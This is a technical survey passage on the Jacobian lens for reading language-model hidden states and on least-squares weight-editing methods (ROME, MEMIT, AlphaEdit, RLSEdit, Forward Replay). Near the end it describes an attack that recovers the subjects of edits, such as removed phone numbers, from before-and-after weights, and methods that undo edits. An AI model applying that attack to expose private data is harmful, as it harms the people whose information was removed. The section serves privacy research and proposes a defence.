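### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), a group at Anthropic, proposed a lens without this incentive in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They replace the learned map by a derivative. A small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position i passes through the remaining layers and changes the last hidden state at position i and at all later positions j. The matrix of partial derivatives, or Jacobian, describes this effect to first order. Its average is

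J_ℓ = E[∂h_(L,j) / ∂h_(ℓ,i)]

taken over positions i, positions j ≥ i and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. The reading is then

softmax(U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Row t of U J_ℓ is the lens's vector for token t at layer ℓ, just as u_t is the vector for token t at the final layer. Computing J_ℓ requires a backward pass for each of the d coordinates of the last state. The default lens instead differentiates the second-to-last layer's state, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

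The derivative for a single prompt depends on what the model happens to be doing with a concept in that prompt. Averaging across many contexts captures what a direction tends to make the model output, but it makes the lens less accurate on any one prompt. The lens also counts effects on later positions, so it can show words that the model is not about to output next. A derivative describes small changes, but the lens applies it to the entire hidden state, so experiments are needed to establish whether the readings mean anything.

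Most of those experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". They put the two lens vectors into a matrix P with two columns, computed the coordinates c = P⁺h, swapped the two entries to get c′, and replaced h with

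h + P(c′ − c)

The swap leaves everything orthogonal to the two vectors unchanged. It changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model represents the animal first and works out the number of legs afterwards. It is also evidence against the possibility that the swap worked only because the "spider" vector contains a bit of "8".

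The Jacobian lens is better than the older lenses at finding intermediate concepts but mostly worse at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues collected six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept, and the Jacobian lens found it most often on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them and substantial on the other four, and the tuned lens came last. On a prompt where the model must get from a planet to its colour, the Jacobian lens gives "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the depth onward. On the two-step prompts, erasing the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as erasing the vectors from the other lenses. The tuned lens predicts the next token best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens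 through most of the network.

They also found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix A_ℓ is close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from b_ℓ. Because b_ℓ is the same for every input, the better predictions at those layers don't show that the tuned lens reads the hidden state better. The Jacobian lens is also noisy there. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain nothing that could be put into words or whether the averaged derivative misses it. Concepts without a single-token name are also a weak point. For example, "blackmail" shows up only as "black".

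The outside evidence is thinner. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduces the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and finds the comparison of lenses persuasive. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) repeats one experiment with both lenses on Minerva-7B, looking for tokens that the model suppresses in 25 prompts. The Jacobian lens found slightly more at every depth, such as 14 against 12 in the first third and 25 against 21 in the band from 61 to 94%. An informal attempt on GPT-2 did not reproduce the advantage, so it may depend on the model or its size. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) argues that including all positions in the average adds noise, and proposes a filtered version. Ready-made lenses for 12 models, including Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS, have been online since July 2026 (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Welcome to the J-Space*), which should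 make further checks easier.

### From reading to writing

The most efficient direction for raising the logit of token t is u_t at the last layer and J_ℓᵀu_t at layer ℓ, where J_ℓ is now the derivative for the given prompt and σ is fixed. This follows from the chain rule, since changing the hidden state at layer ℓ by Δh changes the logit by u_t · J_ℓ Δh.

The two directions can be at right angles. In the rotation example, u_1 is (3, 1), but the best direction for token 1 at the middle layer is (1, −3). Adding u_1 to the middle state leaves token 1's logit at 2.5 and raises token 3's from −0.5 to 5.5, so an edit meant to promote token 1 would make the model predict token 3.

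Real models are less extreme in their later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine similarity between u_t and the Jacobian lens vector for the same token is near zero in the first third of the network, rises to about 0.7 at 58% of the depth, and approaches 1 at the end. If the averaged derivative is accurate, this cosine equals the logit change from a step along u_t divided by the change from the best step of equal length. An edit along u_t at layer 15 of a 48-layer model, 31% of the way through, could then do almost nothing to raise the token's logit. MINT, an editing method from 2023, relies on directions computed from U keeping their meaning in the middle layers. ROME doesn't need this assumption because it searches for its target vector by gradient descent through the model's remaining layers.

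Editing along the right direction changes a behaviour only if the model uses that direction for the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages with different tasks. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish.

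A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readings. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the readings, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

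## Weight edits as constrained least squares: ROME and its successors, from 2020

Replacing a hidden state, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant", changes only one run of the model, so a lasting change has to be made in the weights. Most methods change W, the MLP output matrix, which turns a key k into a value W k. If the block should return the value v* for a particular key k*, we need a new matrix W′ with W′k* = v*. This gives d equations in d × m unknown entries, so infinitely many matrices satisfy them, and most would damage the model's behaviour on other inputs. Least squares is one way to choose among them.

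### A matrix as a memory

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* traces the idea to two papers from 1972, by Teuvo Kohonen and by James Anderson, on how a matrix can store pairs of vectors. To store the pairs (k_1, v_1), …, (k_n, v_n), one adds up their outer products:

W = v_1 k_1ᵀ + … + v_n k_nᵀ

If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then W k_j = v_j, because the products k_iᵀk_j are zero for i ≠ j. If they are not at right angles, the output for k_j also contains every other value v_i, scaled by the overlap k_iᵀk_j. Setting W = V K⁺, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values, minimizes this interference. This W stores all pairs exactly if the keys are linearly independent, which is possible for at most m keys, and otherwise gives the least-squares fit. A matrix that stores key-value pairs in this way is called a linear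 associative memory.

Weight editing treats a trained network's W as if training had stored many pairs in it, and adds or overwrites a few, although nobody actually builds W this way. David Bau and colleagues did this with an image generator in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020). A user picks a few outputs that should look different, and the method changes the weights so that the same change appears in other generated images. Bau's team made the problem manageable by editing only one layer and measuring the error in that layer's output instead of in the finished image.

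### The ROME update

ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, applies the same approach to facts in language models. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). A typical edit makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The key k* comes from the last token of the subject, here "Tower", at one chosen layer.

Write ΔW = W′ − W for the change in the weights and r = v* − W k* for the residual, the change in output that the edit should produce. For an ordinary key k, the edit changes the output by ΔW k, which should be small. Its average squared length over ordinary text is

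E‖ΔW k‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

where C = E[k kᵀ] is the key second moment and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. ROME minimises this quantity subject to ΔW k* = r. With one Lagrange multiplier for each of the d equations, collected in a vector a, setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔW C = a k*ᵀ, so ΔW = a (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The change is an outer product, so it has rank one, although nothing in the problem demanded that. Inserting it into the constraint gives a = r / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), and therefore

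W′ = W + r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

One can also choose W′ to fit a set of stored pairs as well as possible. This gives the same W′ if W is already the least-squares fit to those pairs, because the new error then equals the old error plus the disturbance that ROME minimises.

The formula shows what C does. For any other key k, the output changes by r times the factor

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ shrinks its components along directions in which ordinary keys are large, so the edit acts mostly on whatever is unusual about k*. Substituting the solution back into the objective gives an average disturbance of ‖r‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). Doubling the residual therefore quadruples the disturbance to ordinary text, and for the same residual, editing a key that resembles ordinary ones causes more disturbance than editing an unusual key.

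C has m² entries, about 268 million for m = 16,384. Editors estimate it once per layer from a sample of text, usually Wikipedia, and reuse it for every edit.

### A worked edit

Suppose W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and we apply U from the four-token model directly to W's output, without a residual stream or normalisation. The key k* = (1, 1) gives the value (1, 1) and the logits 4, 2, −2 and −4, so the model predicts token 1. The value v* = (1, −1) would give the logits 2, 4, −4 and −2, so the model would predict token 2. The residual is r = v* − Wk* = (0, −2).

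Suppose the first entry of ordinary keys has a mean square of 4, the second has a mean square of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1.25. The update is the outer product of (0, −2) and (0.2, 0.8), which has rows (0, 0) and (−0.4, −1.6). The new matrix W′ has rows (1, 0) and (−0.4, −0.6), and W′k* is (1, −1) as required.

Replacing C with the identity gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). This matrix also maps k* to (1, −1), but its average disturbance to ordinary keys is 5, compared with 3.2 for ROME. The key (2, 0), for example, lies along the direction where ordinary keys are large. The original matrix maps it to (2, 0), ROME's matrix maps it to (2, −0.8), and the matrix computed without C maps it to (2, −2).

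Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false facts such as the one about the Eiffel Tower, using 7,500 facts for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. They scored each edit for efficacy on the edited prompt, generalisation to paraphrases of it, and specificity on prompts about related subjects, whose answers should stay the same. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-J reached an efficacy of 100% but gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of the prompts about related subjects. ROME was the only tested method that both generalised to paraphrases and mostly preserved the answers about related subjects.

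### Finding the target value

The least-squares solution requires v*, which ROME searches for by gradient descent through the rest of the network rather than computing algebraically. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes this step in applying ROME to a different architecture.

The search for v* keeps the weights fixed and optimises a vector δ, where v* = W k* + δ. It starts with δ = 0 and runs the model on the prompt with the block's output at the last subject token replaced by v*. The loss has three terms. The first is the negative log probability of the new answer, averaged over copies of the prompt with different text in front. The second is a KL divergence that keeps the predictions for a neutral prompt about the same subject close to the original ones, and the third penalises the length of δ. Backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to δ, and a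 few dozen steps are enough.

*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists typical settings for MEMIT, ROME's successor, on GPT-J: at most 25 steps, a learning rate of 0.5, a weight of 0.0625 on the KL term, and a maximum length for δ of 0.75 times that of the original hidden state. Editing 10,000 facts took about nine hours, or a little over three seconds per fact.

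We can connect the search to U with the gradient from the first section, Uᵀ(p − e_t), where t is now the first token of the new answer. The chain rule multiplies it by Jᵀ, where J is the derivative of the last hidden state at the end of the prompt with respect to the value at the subject. Without the other terms in the loss, the first step therefore goes along

Jᵀ(u_t − Σ_j p_j u_j)

and later steps recompute both J and p. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, describe the same edit as a vector δ added to the residual stream and approximate its effect on the logit as u_t · δ, which makes u_t the best direction. This approximation sets J to the identity. It also ignores that the subject usually comes before the end of the prompt, so that attention has to carry the change to the position where the model predicts the answer.

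ROME has a nonlinear step and a linear one. The nonlinear step searches for a target value v*, taking into account everything above the edited layer. The linear step then solves for the new weights exactly, which is possible because W acts linearly on its key. If v* is a poor target, the edit will be poor even though the new weights reproduce v* exactly.

### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. The same group extended it to batches in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT. Let the columns of K be the keys of all the facts in the batch and the columns of R their residuals. MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a squared error and minimises

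‖ΔW K − R‖² + λ E‖ΔW k‖²

where ‖·‖² of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The solution is

ΔW = R Kᵀ(λC + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this relaxation as the main difference between the two objectives. For a single fact, the formula reduces to ROME's with λ added to the denominator:

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (λ + k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

MEMIT changes the output for k* by a fraction q/(λ + q) of the residual, where q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, and letting λ go to zero recovers ROME. In the worked example, q is 1.25. With λ = 1, the output changes by 56% of the residual to (1, −0.11), and token 2 scores only slightly higher than token 1. With λ = 5, it changes by only 20%, and the model still predicts token 1.

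In practice λ is large, 15,000 for GPT-J. The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over ordinary keys is tr(C⁻¹C) = m, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. A single edit with a key for which kᵀC⁻¹k equals this average would deliver 16,384 / (15,000 + 16,384), or 52%, of its residual. This estimate isn't from the MEMIT paper, and the keys of subject tokens may differ from the average.

MEMIT makes up the shortfall by editing several layers (layers 3 through 8 in GPT-J). It searches for one target hidden state at the final layer in the range, then edits the layers in order. Before each edit, it recomputes the difference between the target and the current hidden state at that final layer, and divides it by the number of layers left to edit to get the residual for the current layer.

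The method handled about 100 times as many edits as earlier approaches. When a batch mixed facts about two relations, the results were close to the average of those for each relation alone, so variety in a batch did little harm. But each edit works in only one direction. To change who runs Apple, an editor has to insert "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately.

In *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) brought the batch formula back to image generation, using it to edit an image model's text encoder. They gave the new pairs a weight α and the existing ones 1 − α, with α = 0.5 by default. They found each target by minimizing two losses, one on the encoded text and one on the image model's noise predictions. The method edited up to 1,000 concepts, while images from an earlier closed-form editor lost much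 of their quality above 100.

### Sharing a target among several layers

MEMIT divides the residual among layers on the assumption that a vector added at layer 4 is roughly unchanged when it reaches layer 8. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examines this assumption. A small change δ at an early layer changes the last edited layer by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between. Jδ points in the same direction as δ only if δ is an eigenvector of J with a positive eigenvalue, and MEMIT does not ensure this.

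Some progress is still possible under the weaker condition that the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, is positive definite, because the angle between δ and Jδ is then less than 90 degrees. Liu and colleagues expect this condition to hold often in well-trained networks, but less often as the number of layers in between grows. Even when it holds, a large step at an angle can overshoot and end up further from the target.

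They measured both effects in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by editing 2,000 CounterFact facts in layers 4 to 8. For each layer, the table gives the cosine similarity between δ and Jδ, then the fraction of the original distance to the target that remained after editing that layer.

| Layer | Cosine of δ and Jδ | Left with MEMIT | Left without dividing | Left with Forward Replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
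| 4 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

With MEMIT, the first two edited layers together closed only 9% of the distance between the hidden state and its target. Giving each layer the whole remaining residual closed more of the distance by the end, but the edit at layer 4 initially moved the hidden state away from the target. Editing only layer 8 left 55% of the distance, consistent with the rough estimate of how much one layer can close.

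Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, Forward Replay, which searches for the target at the first edited layer instead of the last. The model then runs forward once with this target in place, and the resulting hidden states at layers 5 to 8 become the targets for those layers. If the edit at layer 4 fully succeeded, the later layers would reach their targets without any edit, so their edits only have to correct the error that remains after layer 4. The search takes about as much compute as MEMIT's, plus a forward pass through four layers. The last column measures distance to this method's own targets, which differ from MEMIT's, so the edit scores are a fairer comparison.

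Generalisation also improved in the batch of 2,000 CounterFact edits, from 78.7% with MEMIT to 93.0%. A rival method that searches separately for targets at the first and last layers reached 90.0% but needed twice as much computation. The KL divergence between the model's outputs on unrelated prompts before and after editing fell from 0.41 to 0.34. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, it fell from 0.60 to 0.09. Most of the change now happens in the first edited layer, and Liu and colleagues leave finding a better way to divide the change among layers as an open problem.

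### Damage from long sequences of edits

Users would correct a deployed model over months, not in one batch, and a second edit can undo the first. In the worked example, W′ has rows (1, 0) and (−0.4, −0.6) after the ROME edit. Suppose the next edit must map the key (1, 0) to the value (1, 1.6). ROME adds 2 to the lower left entry, giving rows (1, 0) and (1.6, −0.6). The new key gets the right value, but k* = (1, 1) gives (1, 1) again, as it did before the first edit. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1.6, −2.6) would satisfy both edits. ROME doesn't find it because C covers only ordinary text, not the first edit.

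In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) studied such sequences by inserting facts into GPT-J one at a time, using 2,000 CounterFact facts for MEMIT. With both ROME and MEMIT, specificity declined steadily as edits accumulated, and the model forgot earlier edits, gradually at first and then all at once. With MEMIT, the model forgot a little over a third as many edits as with ROME. MEMIT was also more robust to single edits that disable the model, but it inserted new facts less reliably.

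Follow-up work in 2024 found that a programming error caused part of ROME's sudden collapse. The released code used two slightly different versions of k* in the same formula, so the denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* did not match the numerator and the update could become far too large. A corrected version, r-ROME, avoids these failures, but edits still interfere with each other.

*AlphaEdit* (2024), by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, protects ordinary text with a hard constraint. *AlphaEdit* allows only weight changes that have no effect on a chosen set of ordinary keys. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the directions at right angles to all of those keys. The method writes the change as ΔW = X P and minimises

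‖X P K − R‖² + ‖X P‖²

For a single batch, the solution, as Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) give it in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, is

ΔW = R KᵀP(K KᵀP + I)⁻¹

For one key this simplifies to r (P k*)ᵀ / (1 + ‖P k*‖²), which produces a fraction ‖P k*‖² / (1 + ‖P k*‖²) of the residual. An edit is therefore weak if k* has only a small component outside the protected directions. In the worked example, ordinary keys vary in both directions, so P is zero and no edit is possible. The same would happen in a real model with enough ordinary keys, so the method must treat directions with very little variance as free. In long sequences of edits, it also penalises changes to the outputs for earlier edits.

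AlphaEdit's constraint helps when edits are applied in sequence, but not when they are applied all at once. When Liu and colleagues tested 2,000 simultaneous edits, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 95.2%, compared with 97.4% for MEMIT. It also changed outputs on unrelated prompts more, with a KL divergence of 0.63 compared with 0.41.

### Recursive least squares

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, keep every edit in the objective. Their method, RLSEdit, chooses the weights after t batches of edits by minimising

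Σ_(i≤t) ‖W K_i − V_i‖² + λ²‖W − W_0‖² + μ²‖W K_0 − V_0‖²

K_i and V_i hold the keys and target values of batch i, W_0 is the original matrix, and K_0 and V_0 are pairs the model should preserve. (Here λ² penalises any change to the weights, and μ² plays the part of MEMIT's λ.) Solving this from scratch after each batch would be expensive, but the solution can be updated recursively:

S_t = S_(t−1) + K_t K_tᵀ, starting from S_0 = λ²I + μ²K_0K_0ᵀ

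W_t = W_(t−1) + (V_t − W_(t−1)K_t) K_tᵀ S_t⁻¹

Apart from the λ² term, the second line differs from MEMIT's update only in that S_t contains the keys of all earlier edits as well as those of ordinary text. Including the earlier keys penalizes any edit that would change their outputs, a penalty ROME lacked in the example.

The Woodbury identity gives the new inverse from the old one, S_(t−1)⁻¹, and requires inverting only a matrix with one row per key in the current batch. The computation needed for each batch therefore doesn't grow with the number of past edits. Wang and colleagues report updates 1.37 to 1.79 times faster than AlphaEdit's.

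They made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and tested all of them at the end, with the following scores in percent.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Qwen2.5-7B: efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 47.6 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 65.2 |
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 53.1 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 94.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
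| RLSEdit | 89.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 | 94.5 | 68.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.8 | 64.5 | 39.7 | 65.7 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

The usual CounterFact scores only measure whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, or the reverse for specificity. A model that no longer gives either answer a consistently higher probability would score about 50%, so ROME and MEMIT had effectively failed on Llama. On ZsRE their efficacy was 1.5% and 1.0%, compared with 70.0% for AlphaEdit and 81.2% for RLSEdit.

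On Qwen, however, AlphaEdit and RLSEdit are about equal, so the large gap on Llama may be due as much to that model as to the methods. Soft constraints also don't prevent forgetting altogether. On Llama, RLSEdit's efficacy for the first 500 edits was 71.2% after all 10,000 edits. The best penalties also differ between models. Removing the λ² term lowered efficacy on Llama to 87.0% but gave the best results on Qwen. Wang and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

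### Linearising the whole network

All these editors need target values because only the edited layer is linear. If the whole network were approximately linear in the edited weights, one could fit its outputs directly. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this in *HypoLoop*, for scientific prediction models instead of language models. Let z be the vector of changes to the chosen weights and G the derivative of the predictions with respect to z. Near the original weights, the predictions are approximately

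q(z) ≈ q(0) + G z

With a squared-error loss, fitting z to new measurements is again a least-squares problem, with penalties on the size of z and on changes to reference predictions. Every fit starts from the original weights rather than the result of the last edit, so the approximation doesn't drift as edits accumulate. The approximation can still fail if the required change is large.

The results across 22 tasks are mixed. With a fixed set of candidate settings, the linearised method reduced the error on a fluid-dynamics task by 38% relative to the best baseline, but increased it by 22% on a molecular lipophilicity task. A version that optimised through the real network and could choose new weights to edit in each round reduced the error on the fluid task by 54 to 71%. Optimising through the real network with a fixed choice of weights did worse than the baseline on that task, so which weights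 were edited seems to have mattered more than the linear approximation.

### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

ROME also requires choosing a layer to edit. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. It then restores the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. On average, restoring the last subject token in the middle layers had a large effect. Edits also worked best at that token, and their generalisation and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that the MLP blocks in those layers store the facts.

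In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers with the largest tracing effects for the fact being edited, as they should if tracing shows where the model stores that fact. They found essentially no such relationship for the usual task of replacing one answer with another. The choice of layer strongly affected success, but once the layer was known, a fact's tracing result added almost nothing to predictions of success. In one variant of the task, tracing effects were somewhat related to success, though much more weakly than the layer was.

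The two findings are compatible, because an average over many facts can peak in the middle layers even if the differences between facts carry no information. The least-squares solution doesn't depend on the storage claim. It requires a layer where the subject's key is distinctive and where some value can make the rest of the network produce the new answer, so an editor can choose a layer by trying several on a sample of facts. A successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact, because a layer can meet both conditions without storing the old answer.

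### Success in free generation

Many published scores come from teacher forcing. When a new answer has several tokens, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens before checking each later one, so an early mistake doesn't affect the rest. Wanli Yang and colleagues argued in 2025 that this overstates how well editing works, and that evaluators should let the model write its own answer and have another language model judge it.

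Liu and colleagues report both kinds of score for their 2,000 edits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In free generation, they count an edit as a success if the tokens match exactly.

| Test | Method | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact, edited prompts | MEMIT | 97.4 | 94.3 |
| CounterFact, paraphrases | MEMIT | 78.7 | 48.0 |
| CounterFact, paraphrases | AlphaEdit | 76.3 | 44.4 |
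| CounterFact, paraphrases | MEMIT with Forward Replay | 93.0 | 61.0 |
| ZsRE, edited prompts | MEMIT | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| ZsRE, paraphrases | MEMIT | 87.6 | 72.6 |
| ZsRE, paraphrases | MEMIT with Forward Replay | 93.6 | 84.3 |

The loss is small for the exact prompt used to find v* and much larger for paraphrases. Better targets recover part of it, but even with Forward Replay the model gives the new answer to only 61% of the CounterFact paraphrases. Exact matching can't easily explain why paraphrases do so much worse. It may be too strict, since it rejects correct answers in different words, but it is applied to the edited prompts too.

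### Recovering and undoing edits

A rank-one update also leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights. Multiplying the ROME update by C gives

ΔW C = r k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For a single ROME edit, every row of ΔW C is a multiple of k*, so anyone with the weights from before and after the edit and an estimate of C can compute the direction of the edited key. For a MEMIT batch, the rank of ΔW normally equals the number of edited facts, and the rows of ΔW C lie in the span of those facts' keys.

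Sun and colleagues turned this into an attack. They compute a key for every name on a list of candidates and check how much of it lies in the recovered space. The wording of the original prompt hardly matters, because the key at the last subject token is nearly the same for different prompts. To find out what the edit was about, they look for prompts on which the edited model's predictions are much more confident than the original model's. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact, they recovered more than 99% of the subjects, and the recovered prompts had a semantic similarity of 88% to the real ones.

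This is a problem when editing is used to protect privacy. If a company edits a model to remove someone's phone number and releases both versions, an attacker can identify the person from the difference between them and get the number from the old version. However, the attacker needs a list of candidates that includes the right names and prompts. Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that adds decoy subjects to the update.

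Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, recover the inserted answer without using the original weights. They made 600 edits with known answers and trained the other weights of the edited layer so that the model outputs the inserted answer when given a fixed meaningless input. For new ROME edits, this recovered the answer 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 96% in Llama 3 and 91% in Qwen2.5. For kinds of facts absent from the training edits, accuracy was 99.7%, 91% and 87%.

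They also found a way to undo an edit without knowing anything about it. A ROME update has rank one and is often large enough to appear among the top singular components of the edited matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the component with the largest singular value had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update. Deleting that component restored the model's original answer for 87% of the edits, and deleting the top 11 restored it for 94.5%.

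The update is less prominent in newer models. In Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20, and deleting one component restored 5% of the original answers. Deleting 15 restored 80%, while in Qwen2.5 the share restored never exceeded 63%. Deletion removed the inserted answer more often than it restored the original. With 15 components deleted, Llama 3 still gave the inserted answer for 6% of the edits and Qwen2.5 for 25%.

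## Target hidden states from the pseudoinverse, from 2023

ROME and MEMIT have to search for their target values because the layers above the edit are nonlinear. The last hidden state only has to be multiplied by U to produce the logits, so a formula can give a target hidden state for any token. *Vocabulary-Defined Semantics* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) computed these targets for the whole vocabulary and used them as reference points for classifying text.

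### Semantic bases

They start from the one-hot vector e_t and treat it as a list of wanted logits, with 1 for token t and 0 for every other token. Multiplying it by the pseudoinverse gives

s_t = U⁺e_t

which they call the semantic basis of token t and regard as the hidden state with the same meaning as the token. The V vectors are not a basis in the usual sense, because a d-dimensional space has room for only d linearly independent vectors. "Pseudoinverse target" is a more neutral name. If the columns of U are linearly independent, the least-squares formula from the first section turns this into

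s_t = (UᵀU)⁻¹u_t

So s_t is the token output vector multiplied by a d-by-d matrix that is the same for all tokens.

ROME multiplies its key by C⁻¹ for a similar reason. C is the average of k kᵀ over ordinary keys, and UᵀU is V times the average of u_t u_tᵀ over the vocabulary. Multiplying by C⁻¹ limits how much an edit affects other keys, and multiplying by (UᵀU)⁻¹ limits how much a hidden state affects other tokens' logits. Among all hidden states that give token t a particular logit, the multiple of s_t has the smallest sum of squared logits.

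In the output layer, u_t reads token t from a hidden state and s_t writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes the same distinction for features in general. In its example, the vectors for the features "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles in the hidden state, but a probe can still read "cat" perfectly if the probe is orthogonal to the vector for "happy". If the vocabulary had at most d tokens with linearly independent output vectors, adding s_t would raise token t's logit by exactly 1 and leave the others unchanged. Real vocabularies are many times larger than d, so they can't meet this condition.

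### How much of the request arrives

The logits at s_t are column t of the matrix UU⁺:

U s_t = UU⁺e_t

Because UU⁺ is an orthogonal projection, these are the closest reachable logits to the one-hot request. Token t's own logit is

c_t = u_tᵀ(UᵀU)⁻¹u_t

This is the realised fraction, the share of the requested 1 that token t gets. Statisticians call this quantity the leverage of a data point in a regression.

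Gu and colleagues do not derive the size of c_t, but its range and mean follow from the properties of a projection. Let Q = UU⁺, so that c_t is the t-th diagonal entry of Q. Since Q is symmetric and QQ = Q, the squared length of column t is e_tᵀQQe_t = e_tᵀQe_t = c_t. One entry of that column is c_t itself, so c_t² cannot exceed c_t, and c_t lies between 0 and 1. The diagonal entries of a projection sum to its rank, which here is d, so the mean of c_t is d/V regardless of what the model has learned.

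| Model | d | V | Mean of c_t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 4,096 | 32,016 | 0.13 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 4,096 | 96,640 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 896 | 151,936 | 0.006 |

In CodeLlama-7B, a target logit of 1 therefore produces an actual logit of 0.13 on average. Dividing s_t by c_t raises the logit to 1, but it also enlarges the unwanted changes to other tokens. Because c_t can be far from the mean for individual tokens, an editor needs to compute it for the tokens in the edit.

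The squares of the other tokens' logits add up to c_t − c_t². If c_t is 0.13 and that sum is spread evenly over CodeLlama's other 32,015 tokens, each of their logits has a magnitude of about 0.002. However, tokens with output vectors similar to u_t will have much larger logits, and one may even exceed token t's.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds token j's logit at s_t by √(c_j c_t), so token j can outrank t only if its realised fraction c_j is larger than c_t. Token t is certain to rank first if c_t is above 1/2, because every other logit is at most √(c_t − c_t²), which is then smaller than t's own logit, c_t. The c_t sum to d, so fewer than 2d tokens can have this guarantee. In Llama-3-8B, 2d is about 6% of the vocabulary.

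### Token vector against pseudoinverse target

In the four-token model, with output vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the matrix UᵀU is diagonal with entries 36 and 4. The target for token 1 is

s_1 = (3/36, 1/4) = (1/12, 1/4)

and its logits are 1/2, 0, 0 and −1/2. By symmetry, c_t is 1/2 for every token, which agrees with d/V = 2/4. Using u_1 itself as the hidden state gives the logits 10, 8, −8 and −10.

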